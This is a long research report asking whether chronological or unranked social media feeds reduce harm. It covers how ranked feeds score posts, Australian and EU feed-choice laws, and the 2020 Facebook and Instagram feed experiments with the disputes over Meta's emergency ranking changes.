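# Does removing optimization remove harm? Evidence from experiments with unranked feeds

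## What unranked feeds are and why their safety is in question

A social media feed is the stream of posts a person sees on opening Facebook, Instagram, TikTok or X. Early feeds mostly showed posts from accounts the person followed, newest first. The large platforms have since moved to ranked feeds, also called algorithmic feeds, in which a model predicts how each user will react to each available post, and the platform uses those predictions to choose and order the posts. An unranked feed is any feed without predictive ranking, including one that a platform fills with posts at random. The best-known kind is the chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first, usually only from followed accounts.

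Ranking serves a commercial purpose. Companies tune their feeds to maximize session length, engagement and return visits, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech research centre at Columbia University, because these measures represent the attention that they sell to advertisers. Engagement here means measured use of a platform, such as time spent, likes, comments, reshares and clicks. The same predictions help people find things they care about, but critics also blame them for stoking division and for making people addicted to their phones, as the newsletter AI Snake Oil observes in *What is algorithmic amplification and why should we care?*

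Many people conclude from this that switching off ranking and showing posts in chronological order will remove the harm that ranking caused. This report examines that claim. It can be false even if the critics are right about ranking, because a chronological feed may cause harm in other ways. There is some reason to worry about this, since the chronological feeds that researchers gave to Facebook and Instagram users in 2020 contained more material from untrustworthy sources and produced no measurable change in polarization.

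### How a ranked feed is built

On 31 March 2023 Twitter, now X, published the source code of its recommendation algorithm. In *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2023) found that it was a standard engagement prediction algorithm, like those most major platforms use. One general description therefore fits much of the industry, though the details differ between companies and change often.

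When a user opens the app, the system first gathers candidate posts from accounts and groups the user follows, along with posts from strangers that people with similar habits to the user's have responded to. A model then estimates the probability that the user will take each of several actions on each post, such as liking, commenting on or resharing it. The model learns to make these estimates from records of what users did with earlier posts. Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* treats this engagement prediction as the core of the system.

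A single ordering needs a single number, so the system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. The company chooses the weights, and in doing so it decides how many likes a comment is worth. Next come demotions, rules that lower posts the company judges harmful or unreliable without deleting them. A simple demotion multiplies the score by a number below one. In symbols, the score of post *p* for user *u* is

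$$\text{score}(p,u) = d_p \sum_k w_k \, P(k \mid p,u)$$

where *P(k | p, u)* is the predicted probability of action *k*, *w* is the weight on that action, and *d* is the demotion factor, which equals 1 for an ordinary post. The system then sorts the candidates from the highest score to the lowest, often with some final adjustments, for example to keep one author from filling the screen.

To illustrate these steps with invented numbers, suppose a like has weight 1, a comment 10 and a reshare 20. The three available posts are a cousin's holiday photo, an inflammatory political claim that fact-checkers have rated false, and a local newspaper report. The political claim has a demotion factor of 0.3.

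| Post | Age | Like | Comment | Reshare | Weighted sum | After demotion | Ranked place | Place by time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 3 hours | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.005 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 2 | 2 |
| Political claim | 20 minutes | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 1.90 | 0.57 | 3 | 1 |
| Newspaper report | 9 hours | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1 | 3 |

The photo is by far the most likely to get a like, yet it has the lowest weighted sum because comments and reshares count for so much more. The political claim is the most likely to get both, and it would rank first with 1.90 points if the company did nothing further. The prediction step does not assess whether a post is true, and a post that provokes people can outscore one that pleases them, which is what critics complain about. The demotion then cuts the claim's score to 0.57 and moves it to the bottom of the feed.

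Sorting the same three posts by age puts the false claim at the top, because it is only twenty minutes old. Different ages would have given a different order. The order by age has nothing to do with the quality of the posts, and the demotion no longer has any effect.

### What a chronological feed removes and what it keeps

The media researchers Angus and Nagappa, in *Australians could soon be able to choose what appears*, object to the phrase "non-algorithmic feed" because a chronological feed still follows an algorithm, though an exceptionally simple one. It collects posts and shows the newest first, which still favors some posts over others.

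Chronological feeds most obviously favor accounts that post a lot. If a user follows 50 accounts, of which 49 post once a day and one posts 20 times, the busy account supplies 20 of the day's 69 posts, or 29 percent, even if the user has never shown any interest in them. Its posts are also more likely to be near the top when the user opens the app. A ranking model would learn to leave most of them out if the user always scrolled past. Anyone who wants attention in a chronological feed, whether a newsroom, a spammer or a political campaign, has a reason to post often and at the hours when people open the app.

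Switching to a chronological feed also removes demotions, though this loss is less visible. The platform can still delete posts and suspend accounts, because those measures act before posts are ordered. But it can no longer demote a post by lowering its ranking score, because posts have no score. The loss could matter most for posts that spread from person to person, which Narayanan describes as highly amenable to demotion. For example, if each person who sees a post passes it on to 0.9 new people on average, one initial viewer leads to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 viewers in total. If a demotion cuts that rate by a third, to 0.6, the total falls by three quarters, to 2.5. Removing the demotion brings the total back to 10.

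A chronological feed also usually draws on a smaller pool of posts. Angus and Nagappa note that much of what appears in today's feeds may come from accounts the user has never encountered before, and a feed of followed accounts leaves most of it out. In the example above, a user who did not follow the local newspaper would not see its report. Depending on whom the user follows, this could remove a stranger's conspiracy video or a useful correction. Material that followed accounts post or share would remain, which is why Angus and Nagappa warn that even a strictly chronological feed can contain rage bait, misinformation and misogyny.

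Moving someone from a ranked to a chronological feed changes the order of posts, the pool they come from and the safeguards that apply to them. It may also change how long the person stays, and therefore how much they see. An experiment that compares the two feeds measures the combined effect of all these changes. If exposure to false news goes up, researchers cannot tell from the comparison alone whether recency, the missing demotions or the narrower pool was responsible.

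Removing ranking leaves much of the product unchanged. A chronological feed can still have endless scrolling, public like counts and posts that disappear after a day, and the platform can still collect data about the user.

### Who acts on the claim

Legislators in the European Union and Australia have written feed choice into law. Part of the case for doing so is the expectation that an unranked feed would reduce harm, though not all of them promised it would be safe, and some defend the choice as a matter of autonomy. In the Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Digital duty of care summary of consultation outcomes* (2026), online safety advocates and experts named algorithms as a major driver of harm, citing radicalisation and the amplification of extreme views, among other examples. They suggested, among other remedies, letting users disable recommender systems, the software that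 selects and ranks posts. The Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* (2026) reports similar reasoning in the review behind the government's reforms, which held that recommender systems can amplify harmful content and that companies have a commercial incentive to maximize engagement.

Article 38 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires very large platforms and search engines to offer, for every recommender system they use, at least one option "which is not based on profiling". The compliance firm Prighter reproduces the article in *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. In EU data protection law, profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person, such as their interests or behaviour.

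A right to a feed without personalization does not guarantee a chronological one. TikTok announced in 2023 that its European feeds without personalization would show popular local and global videos, according to The Rundown AI's *Australia wants users to choose whether their default feed is personalized*. Such a feed makes no prediction about the individual user, but it still favours the videos that have drawn the most engagement from everyone else. TikTok described its chronological feeds of followed accounts and friends separately.

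Australia's government instead plans to let users choose their default feed. It released the plan on 8 September 2026 with draft legislation for a "digital duty of care", a general obligation on online services to keep their users safe. Under the plan, described in the Prime Minister of Australia's *My Feed, My Way*, platforms must send new and existing users a notification offering a choice between personalised recommendations and a feed of only the friends and creators they follow.

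The draft law was vaguer than the announcement. The Department of Infrastructure's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) did not itself include an opt-out. It let the minister require "user empowerment tools" from specified services through a later legal instrument, and the new duty was to start 12 months after royal assent. It also defined a "recommender feature" broadly, as the ability to select material using any information associated with a user's account and display it to that user. Read literally, this definition seems to cover chronological feeds too, because the list of accounts a person follows is information associated with their account.

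Parliament passed an amended version on 25 November 2026. The vote was 97 to 43 in the House of Representatives and 36 to 23 in the Senate, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026). The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, called the law a "blank check for political censorship" and promised to repeal it if his party wins the 2028 election. Stan (2026), in *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech*, reported that the law takes effect in a year, requires platforms to offer an easily found switch to turn off algorithmic feeds, and allows fines of up to 5 percent of global revenue.

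The vote's practical effect depends largely on rules that the government has yet to settle. The technology site GeekRadar, in *Australia's online safety vote puts the default social feed in users' hands* (2026), pointed out that the vote gave the minister the power to decide which services must offer the choice and how the controls work, and that officials were still consulting on this. It also noted that the announced alternative specifies which accounts the posts come from but not their order. Unless the rules specify the order, a platform could presumably rank posts from followed accounts by predicted engagement and still call the result a following feed. Because the transition lasts 12 months, there will be no Australian evidence on any of this before late 2027.

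Experts in Australia mostly welcomed the plan. Brooke Nickel, a public health researcher at the University of Sydney, told Scimex in *Proposed 'My feed, my way' laws* (2026) that control over algorithmic content could protect people from repeated exposure to misleading health claims. Most reservations came from people who supported the plan's aim. Interviewed for *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* (Pearlman, 2026), Rashina Hoda, a professor of software engineering at Monash University, questioned how many users would opt out after decades of living with default settings. Most of the experts in that report would have preferred making ranked feeds opt-in. Analysts in the report also said that platforms had got around the European rule, partly by making the option hard to find.

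Michael Davis, a legal researcher writing for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), found that the draft imposed no duty to protect adults from harms associated with design features such as recommender systems. Adults would therefore rely heavily on the opt-out for protection from those harms.

Dali Kaafar, who directs the Cyber Security Hub at Macquarie University, called an opt-out "the weakest version of a good idea" because the platform keeps collecting data and profiling users after they turn off the recommended feed (Wilkes, 2026, *Australia could switch off social media algorithms under new law*). Kaafar wanted the safer setting to be the default and wanted limits on what these systems can optimize for. Angus and Nagappa had made much the same argument a week before the draft appeared, saying that the better question is what platforms ask their algorithms to optimize for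 and who decides.

### Capability, optimization strength and target

That argument depends on how one system is "less" than another, and the phrase "turn off the algorithm" doesn't specify this. A system can be "less" in several ways, and there is no reason to expect them all to have the same effect on harm.

Capability is what a system is able to do, whatever its objective. A feed is less capable if its model predicts behaviour badly, perhaps because it has little data about the user. Such a feed still optimizes for engagement but makes more mistakes. Some of these mistakes will be harmless and dull, but others may show the user material that a better model would have left out.

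Optimization strength is how hard a system is pushed towards its target, the quantity it is optimized for. A platform can keep the same model and target but push less hard, for example by choosing each post from a smaller set of candidates. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 1,000 random candidates averages about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, compared with about 1.5 for the best of 10. If high scores go along with something harmful, such as outrage, choosing from fewer candidates should reduce it, along with anything people value that the score also reflects.

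Changing the target does not change capability or strength. A platform could use the same model architecture, data and number of candidates to rank posts by how useful people later say they found them. This is the change that Kaafar and Angus and Nagappa have in mind, and it requires ranking to continue.

A chronological feed does not fit neatly under any of these headings. It discards the predictive model, so in one sense it has no capability. But it orders posts strictly by recency, which means it fully optimizes a different and very crude target. Results from chronological feeds are therefore direct evidence about the proposal to replace ranking with chronological order, but only indirect evidence about the broader idea that weaker optimization is safer.

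A similar idea has some support in AI safety. If an advanced AI model turns out to be unsafe, or its developer cannot tell whether it is, one natural plan is to hand its work to a fallback, a system that takes over when the main one is judged unsafe or unavailable. The usual candidate is a weaker or earlier model, and the assumption is that a less capable or less optimized model is safe. The analogy with feeds is loose, since a language model that carries out tasks can fail in ways that a list of posts cannot, but the same ambiguity is present. A smaller model is less capable, and a model with less training towards human approval ratings has been optimized less strongly, but neither fact establishes that the model has a good target or has kept the safeguards of the model it replaces.

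### What the experiments measure

To test the claim about feeds, researchers need outcomes they can measure. Engagement is the easiest because platforms record it automatically. Researchers can also measure exposure, meaning what appeared on a person's screen, when a platform cooperates or when volunteers install software that captures their feeds. Attitudes are harder, and most of the experiments measure them with surveys about politics.

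Affective polarization is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one. Researchers often measure it by asking people to rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), so someone who gives their own party 75 and the other party 25 has a gap of 50 points. Issue polarization is how far apart partisans stand on policy questions such as immigration or gun control. The two can change independently. For example, supporters of rival parties may come to dislike each other more while their views on taxes stay the same.

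These measures cover only some of the harms the laws are meant to address. The Australian government's list of harms to young people includes content that promotes eating disorders, pornography, bullying and hostility towards women. A finding that a chronological feed left political attitudes unchanged would provide little evidence about any of those.

Some participants in these experiments also switch away from the feed they were assigned. Researchers usually account for this by estimating an intention-to-treat effect, which is the average difference between the groups as assigned, whether or not people kept their feed. For example, researchers might assign 1,000 people to a chronological feed and see 400 of them switch straight back. If the other 600 each spend 10 minutes less a day on the app and the 400 don't change their use, the intention-to-treat effect is a fall of 6 minutes. Dropping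 the 400 from the analysis would raise the estimate to 10 minutes, but it would make the comparison less reliable because people who keep a chronological feed probably differ from those who abandon it.

The same arithmetic applies to a legal right to switch, and it illustrates Hoda's worry about inertia. If 5 percent of users turned ranking off and each spent 10 fewer minutes a day on the app, average daily use across the platform would fall by half a minute. That calculation leaves out spillovers, the effects of one person's feed on other people. If enough users left ranked feeds, publishers and campaigns might change what they post, which would affect what everyone sees, including users who kept ranking on. An experiment that compares individuals on a platform where nearly everyone else still has a ranked feed will not measure this effect.

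## The 2020 experiment with chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram

The best-known test of a chronological feed took place on Facebook and Instagram around the US presidential election of November 2020. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave randomly chosen volunteers a chronological feed for three months while the others kept the usual ranked one. The volunteers with the chronological feed spent less time on the platforms. A larger share of what they saw was political or came from untrustworthy sources, though on Facebook they saw less incivility. Their political attitudes did not detectably change.

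The experiment bears directly on the claim that switching off ranking removes harm, because it made the change that many critics ask for and did so on two of the largest platforms. It depended on Meta, which owns both platforms and altered Facebook's ranked feed during the experiment.

### How the experiment worked

In August 2020, the researchers recruited adults living in the United States through survey invitations at the top of Facebook and Instagram feeds, according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023). They invited participants to take five surveys, share data on their activity on the platform, and let software track their internet use elsewhere. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and about 21,000 on Instagram.

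The researchers assigned feeds at random, so the two groups should have been alike on average at the start. The treatment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, which covered nearly six weeks of campaigning, the vote on 3 November and seven weeks of dispute over the result. In a companion experiment with the same treatment dates, the first two surveys went out between 31 August and 23 September, before any feed changed, so the researchers had a record of people's starting attitudes.

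People who accept an invitation like this are unusual. In another companion experiment, on reshared posts, 1.3 percent of those who saw the invitation agreed to take part. The volunteers were also heavy users, and those who kept the ranked feed spent 73 percent more time on the platform each day than the average US user.

To estimate the effect on users in general, Guess and colleagues weighted participants by predicted ideology, number of friends, number of political pages followed and days active, among other traits. For example, if people who follow many political pages made up 20 percent of participants but only 10 percent of all users, each would count half as much. Researchers call the weighted result a population average treatment effect and the unweighted one a sample average treatment effect. The weighted result describes a more typical group of users but is less precise, because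 a few people with large weights can sway it.

Weighting can only correct for traits that the researchers measured. If people who volunteer for election research hold firmer political views than otherwise similar users, even the weighted results will come from people who are unusually hard to persuade.

### Time spent on the platforms

The University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* compares both groups with the average US user who is active at least monthly. On Facebook, the group with the ranked feed spent 73 percent more time per day than that average user, and the group with the chronological feed spent 37 percent more. The chronological feed therefore cut time spent by about 21 percent (1.37 / 1.73 ≈ 0.79). On Instagram, it cut time spent by about 11 percent.

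Iyer overstates the effect by more than a factor of three in reporting that the chronological group spent 73 percent less time than the control group. The 73 percent appears to be the difference between the control group and the average user.

Participants with a chronological feed also liked, commented and reshared less. Their time on Facebook fell by more than the 8 percent that Dean Eckles, who worked for Facebook as an employee or contractor until 2017, had predicted in writing before seeing the results. Eckles (2023), *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions*, suggests a feedback loop that had three months to build up, in which people who log in less also post less, so they get fewer likes and comments and have less reason to log in.

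Some of the lost time went to other apps. Among Instagram users, the chronological group spent 36 percent more time on TikTok and 20 percent more on YouTube. Over the whole study, that came to 2.19 extra hours on TikTok and 5.63 on YouTube, or roughly a minute and a half and just under four minutes a day. The increases are small, but TikTok and YouTube also rank by prediction, so a person who leaves one ranked feed may spend more time in another. For someone worried about compulsive use, the total time across all apps matters, and the fall on Instagram alone overstates how much that total changed.

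### What people saw

The chronological feed changed the mix of posts much more on Facebook than on Instagram. The table shows each content type's average share of the feed and the relative change under chronological order, using figures from the University of Texas at Austin release.

| Type of content | Share on Facebook | Change on Facebook | Share on Instagram | Change on Instagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
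| Political | 13.5% | +15.2% | 5.3% | +4.8% |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +68.8% | 1.3% | +22.1% |
| Uncivil | 3.2% | −43% | 1.6% | No decrease |

The 68.8 percent increase started from a low base and brought the share of content from untrustworthy sources on Facebook to a little over 4 percent. These figures count everything those sources posted, whether true or false, so they do not measure the share of posts that were false.

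These changes are in shares of the feed, and people with a chronological feed also spent less time looking at it. If Facebook users saw about as many posts per minute as before, the number of posts they saw from untrustworthy sources would still have risen by about a third (1.688 × 0.79 = 1.33). The number of uncivil posts would have fallen by 55 percent, compared with a 43 percent fall in their share. The number of political posts would have fallen by about 9 percent, even though their share rose.

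Iyer reports that the chronological feed also reduced the share of posts from like-minded sources (friends, pages and groups whose politics matched the user's) from 53.7 to 48.1 percent of the Facebook feed, and the share from cross-cutting sources, those on the other political side, from 20.7 to 18.7 percent. By subtraction, everything else rose from about 26 to 33 percent, and Guess and colleagues found that content from moderate friends and from sources with mixed audiences increased. This is some evidence that a chronological feed can weaken an echo chamber, though it did not bring more contact with the other side.

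On Facebook, the chronological feed was better by one measure of harm and worse by another, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that ranking just adds harm to an otherwise harmless feed. The ranked feed apparently promoted incivility, or at least failed to limit it, while limiting posts from sources with a record of misinformation.

Eckles had predicted a large increase in the share of untrustworthy content, reasoning that a chronological feed would show more posts from Facebook groups and other non-friends, including many that would normally rank poorly. Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn From the First Studies* adds that Facebook users had joined groups and followed pages on the understanding, conscious or not, that ranking would hide most of the posts. In a chronological feed, all of those posts compete for space, with no penalty for people who post constantly.

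These accounts are plausible, and the loss of demotions may also have mattered, but the experiment cannot separate these causes. Before the results came out, Eckles noted that a lot depended on how much of the ranking system the researchers had turned off, for example on whether an early filter still caught spam. A chronological feed might produce a smaller increase on a platform where people follow fewer groups or where filters are stronger.

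### What happened to political attitudes

Guess and colleagues had expected a chronological feed to reduce both affective and issue polarization. They also expected that it would lead people to learn less about the campaign and recent news, and to participate less in politics, online and offline.

The surveys showed almost no sign of either the benefits or the drawbacks. The next table shows approximate weighted effects, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets. Effects are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers are spread, and a negative number means the outcome was lower with a chronological feed.

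| Outcome | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Affective polarization | 0.00 (−0.03 to 0.03) | 0.00 (−0.02 to 0.02) |
| Issue polarization | 0.02 (−0.01 to 0.04) | 0.01 (−0.02 to 0.03) |
| News knowledge | −0.01 (−0.07 to 0.03) | 0.02 (−0.03 to 0.06) |

Every interval includes zero. Self-reported turnout did not detectably change either. Political activity on the platform did fall, by about 0.12 standard deviations on Facebook, which is not surprising because people were using Facebook less.

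The confidence intervals are more informative than the lack of a significant effect because they limit how much the chronological feed could have reduced polarization. They exclude a reduction in affective polarization of more than about 0.03 standard deviations on Facebook and 0.02 on Instagram. If the gap between people's ratings of the two parties had a standard deviation of 30 points on a 100-point scale, an effect of 0.03 would be just under one point. For issue polarization, the intervals exclude a reduction of more than about 0.01 standard deviations on Facebook and 0.02 on Instagram.

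The paper concluded that its findings "rule out even modest effects", as quoted in Reason's *Our News Feeds Ourselves* (2023). That is fair by the rule of thumb many psychologists use, in which 0.2 standard deviations is a small effect, but it looks stronger than the evidence when effects are compared with the growth of polarization over time. In *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, Tom Cunningham, an economist who used to work at Facebook and Twitter, puts the rise in American affective polarization at 1.1 standard deviations over 40 years, or a little under 0.03 a year on average. The Facebook interval is therefore wide enough that a chronological feed could have undone about a year's worth of the national increase within three months. Nothing in the data suggests that it did, but the experiment could easily have missed an effect of that size, which would matter to a policymaker.

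Eckles had expected this problem and predicted effects of 0.02 standard deviations or less on all the survey outcomes. An interval of plus or minus 0.03 implies a standard error of about 0.015, so a true effect of 0.02 would reach statistical significance only about one time in four.

Even with this limited power, the unweighted Facebook data show a drop in news knowledge of 0.035 standard deviations, with a 95 percent interval from −0.061 to −0.008, as Eckles points out. The weighted estimate is smaller and its interval includes zero, so the loss may be confined to the kind of heavy user who volunteered. It is also a single significant result among many outcomes, which weakens it as evidence. Still, the researchers predicted a decline, and people who spend less time on Facebook plausibly come across less news.

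The researchers do not know why attitudes didn't change when feeds changed so much. The project's academic leaders, Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, suggest in the University of Texas at Austin release that three months may be too short, that the platforms had already existed for a long time, or that people get their political information from many other places. Earlier exposure to a ranked feed could also have effects that last after the ranking stops. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) investigated this possibility. Most of the participants' friends also still had ranked feeds, which shaped what those friends saw and shared.

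Cunningham takes this argument furthest, arguing that the total effect of social media on polarization could be 10 or 20 times what the 2020 feed experiments would measure. Those experiments changed individual users' feeds for about a month and a half before the outcome surveys, while whole populations have been exposed to social media for years. Multiplying the ceiling of 0.03 by 10 or 20 gives 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations, between a quarter and just over half of the 40-year rise. Cunningham acknowledges that the multipliers are rough guesses. The reasoning also relies partly on the experiments having cut exposure to political content by 15 percent, which fits the chronological feed poorly because that feed raised the share of political content.

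Cunningham doubts that social media explains most of the rise in polarization. Polarization had been growing for 20 years before social media existed, much of the growth since 2014 was among people without internet access, and other countries have not seen a similar increase. If Cunningham is right, even a perfect feed could have reduced polarization only to a limited extent.

### Meta's part in the research

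Outside researchers needed Meta's help to run this experiment because only the company could change people's feeds and record what appeared in them. Researchers at Meta proposed the partnership to Stroud, at the University of Texas at Austin, and Tucker, at New York University, who picked 15 more academics. Under the agreement, Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or logistical reasons. It could not suppress findings, and the academic lead authors had final authority over the papers' content. The team registered its hypotheses and analysis plans in advance.

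Meta paid for the research, but the academics took no money from the company. This protected them from one conflict of interest but limited their access to data. Academics who work with platforms often become temporary employees, which gives them access to raw data. These academics did not, so they never had individual users' platform data on their own computers. They checked code and watched over shared screens as Meta's researchers ran analyses.

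The project's own observer, Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, sat in on some 350 virtual meetings, spent more than 500 hours observing and conducted 41 interviews. Wagner concluded that the studies were rigorous and trustworthy but that the project, in which the academics had "independence by permission from Meta", should not be a model for others (Hendrix, 2023, *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*).

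Several incidents explain that phrase. One team asked for data on who follows whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher said the company could have provided network data after all. Wagner could not tell whether the refusal had been evasion or a misunderstanding. Former employees had said that Meta's researchers would answer precise questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer what they knew.

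Meta also influenced the order of the papers. Its researchers recommended finishing the feed experiments first, and told Wagner these were probably the least likely to find large effects. So the first headlines were about how little Facebook's algorithm mattered. Wagner notes that this choice also had an innocent reason, since experiments are quicker to analyze than the project's other data.

The restriction that matters most for judging ranked feeds was Meta's limit on what the academics could test. Some of them wanted to invent interventions that might reduce polarization or make people's beliefs more accurate, but Meta was not interested and only let them turn existing features off or down. The study therefore compared Meta's own ranking with no predictive ranking, and did not test a feed that ranks posts towards a better target.

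Meta's public account of the results went further than the papers did. Nick Clegg (2023), then the company's president of global affairs, wrote in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* that they added to a body of research showing "little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful 'affective' polarization". That claim depends heavily on the word "alone", since few critics say social media is the only cause. *Science* objected to Clegg's interpretation, and Wagner told Hendrix that some of the claims went beyond both the papers and the wider research. Failing to detect an effect from removing ranking for three months is much weaker evidence than Clegg's wording suggests.

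### The emergency changes to the ranked feed

A more serious challenge is that Meta changed the control group's feed during the experiment. It made 63 temporary "break glass" changes to Facebook's ranked feed, intended to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible around the election. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) argues that this undermines the study's comparison between a chronological feed and Facebook's normal one, because for much of the experiment the control group's feed had been altered to limit such news.

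The changes began around the start of November, according to UCD, the Dublin university where one of the critics works. That was more than a month into the experiment. Facebook went back to its earlier algorithm in March 2021, according to Courthouse News, well after the experiment had ended. The public still doesn't know exactly when most of the 63 changes were made or what effects they had.

Bagchi and colleagues estimated the combined effect using a separate dataset from Meta on how often Facebook users viewed links to news articles. Between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021, the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets was about 24 percent lower than before. In the experiment, the untrustworthy share was 40.9 percent lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. (Apart from rounding, this is the 68.8 percent increase above, expressed with the chronological feed as the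 base.) Bagchi and colleagues conclude that the emergency changes may account for a considerable part of the gap.

How large a part can be worked out roughly. Set the untrustworthy share in the chronological feed at 1, so that the share in the ranked feed is 0.591. If the emergency changes had cut the ranked feed's share by 24 percent for the whole experiment, then without them it would have been

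$$\frac{0.591}{1 - 0.24} \approx 0.78$$

With the correction, the ranked feed would still have had about 22 percent less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, so switching to chronological order would have raised the share of untrustworthy content by about 29 percent instead of 69.

That calculation probably overcorrects, because the emergency changes were not in place for the whole experiment. If they began on 3 November, they covered 51 of its 91 days. If people also viewed similar amounts of content throughout, the average cut over the whole experiment was 24 × 51/91, or about 13 percent. The ranked feed without emergency changes then comes out at 0.68, and the chronological feed's share would be about 46 percent higher. For the gap to disappear, the emergency changes would have had to cut the ranked feed's untrustworthy share by about 73 percent on each of those 51 days.

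Both versions apply a number from one study to another that measured something different. The experiment counted any post by a source with two or more misinformation reports. Bagchi and colleagues counted views of links to outlets that the rating service Media Bias/Fact Check scored as mixed or worse for factual reporting, and included only links that people had shared at least 100 times. They got similar results with ratings from another service, NewsGuard, but neither measure would count a false claim in a post with no link.

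The calculation also assumes that the emergency changes caused the whole fall of 24 percent and did not affect the chronological feed. Both assumptions could be wrong. The fall was measured by comparing periods before and after the changes, in the middle of an extraordinary election, and the critics themselves warn that a surge in election misinformation might have increased their estimate. If the changes reduced what people reshared, participants with chronological feeds may also have seen less untrustworthy material, and the true gap in normal times could be larger than these figures suggest. The arithmetic shows at most that a correction of about the size the critics propose would not change the direction of the result.

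The dispute may matter more for the attitude results. The emergency changes could have made the ranked feed less polarizing than usual, as well as more reliable. If so, the experiment could have missed a benefit of leaving the ordinary feed that critics complain about, because participants left a milder version. A similar calculation isn't possible here, because nobody has measured how much the changes affected polarization.

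*Science* published the criticism in September 2024 alongside an editorial, *Context matters in social media* (Thorp and Vinson, 2024). Holden Thorp, the journal's editor in chief, said no correction was warranted but readers of the paper needed to know of the concerns, especially with another election approaching. Meta said it had been transparent with the researchers about its actions, and both the company and its research partners said it had no control over the paper's conclusions. These remarks come from a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. The journal later published a correction (Guess, 2024) on 6 December, but the correction's listing does not connect it to the emergency changes.

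The paper acknowledged that its results might have been different with another ranking system. That caveat is fair, but it did not tell readers that the ranking system had changed partway through. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, a later critique of the partnership, says that none of the project's original publications explicitly mentioned the emergency measures. It was responding to *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, in which two members of the project, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), rejected the charge that the academics gave Meta control over how they coded their variables, though they agreed with their critics that companies have too much power over access to data. Whether Meta controlled the coding is a separate question from whether readers should have been told about the 63 changes, and the critics have the better case on the second question.

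The two sides disagree less about the value of ranking than the dispute suggests. Bagchi and colleagues conclude that feed algorithms can reduce misinformation and that Meta might have done well to keep the emergency version. They object that the company could make its ranked feed safer and then chose to stop. On this reading, the amount of untrustworthy content in a ranked feed depends heavily on decisions that a company can reverse within months.

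Meta has since made more such decisions, including ending third-party fact-checking in the United States in April 2025 (UTS, *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare*, 2026). The replacement, Community Notes, reduces resharing once a note appears, but notes typically arrive after a post has gone viral. If today's ranked feed does less to hold back untrustworthy sources than the one in 2020, users would now lose less of that protection by switching to chronological order, though the 2020 experiment cannot show how much less.

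## Experiments that removed posts, sources or the whole platform

The chronological feed changed several things at once. Meta and its outside academic partners also ran experiments around the 2020 election that kept the ranking. Three of them each removed one kind of post: reshared posts, posts from politically like-minded sources, or posts from untrustworthy sources. A fourth paid people to deactivate their accounts.

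Removing posts changed what people saw, sometimes substantially, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes. People who left Facebook knew less about the news, took less part in politics and felt slightly better. Their attitudes towards the other party may have softened a little.

### Taking posts out of a ranked feed

A reshare passes someone else's post on to a user's own friends or followers, which is how posts go viral. The researchers removed all reshared posts from some volunteers' Facebook feeds for three months. They expected polarization to fall, because people would see less inflammatory material, and knowledge of the campaign to fall too. Iyer reports that 14.6 million users saw the invitation and 193,880 agreed to take part, though the second figure appears to include everyone who consented, not only the people in this comparison.

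Without reshares, the share of the feed that came from friends fell by 10 percentage points, while the share from groups rose by 8 points and the share from pages by 2. Time on Facebook fell by about 5 percent, from 73 percent above the average user's to 64 percent above it (1.64 / 1.73 ≈ 0.95), compared with a fall of 21 percent under the chronological feed. Participants did not spend significantly more time on other platforms.

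The feed also contained less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources. Iyer writes that untrustworthy news fell from 6.2 to 2.5 percent, but those numbers probably describe all political news. In the chronological experiment, untrustworthy sources supplied only 2.6 percent of the control group's ranked Facebook feed, and the two experiments seem to have shared that control group. Both report a control group that got 53.7 percent of its content from like-minded sources and spent 73 percent more time on Facebook than the average user. If Iyer's numbers do describe all political news, it fell by 60 percent, and the fall in untrustworthy news is unclear.

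None of this detectably changed polarization, trust in the media, belief in the election's legitimacy or support for political violence. News knowledge fell in the unweighted data, but the weighted estimate was indistinguishable from zero, the same pattern as in the chronological experiment. A loss of knowledge is plausible because reshares had carried both reliable and unreliable news.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested whether social media polarizes people by surrounding them with their own side. The experiment included 23,377 Facebook users and ran over the same three months as the chronological experiment. A Facebook model scored each user's politics from 0 (left) to 1 (right), and each page or group got the average score of its audience. For half of the participants, the researchers demoted all posts from friends,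 pages and groups on the participant's own side, including holiday photos and recipes. They used the strongest demotion that would not leave some people's feeds nearly empty.

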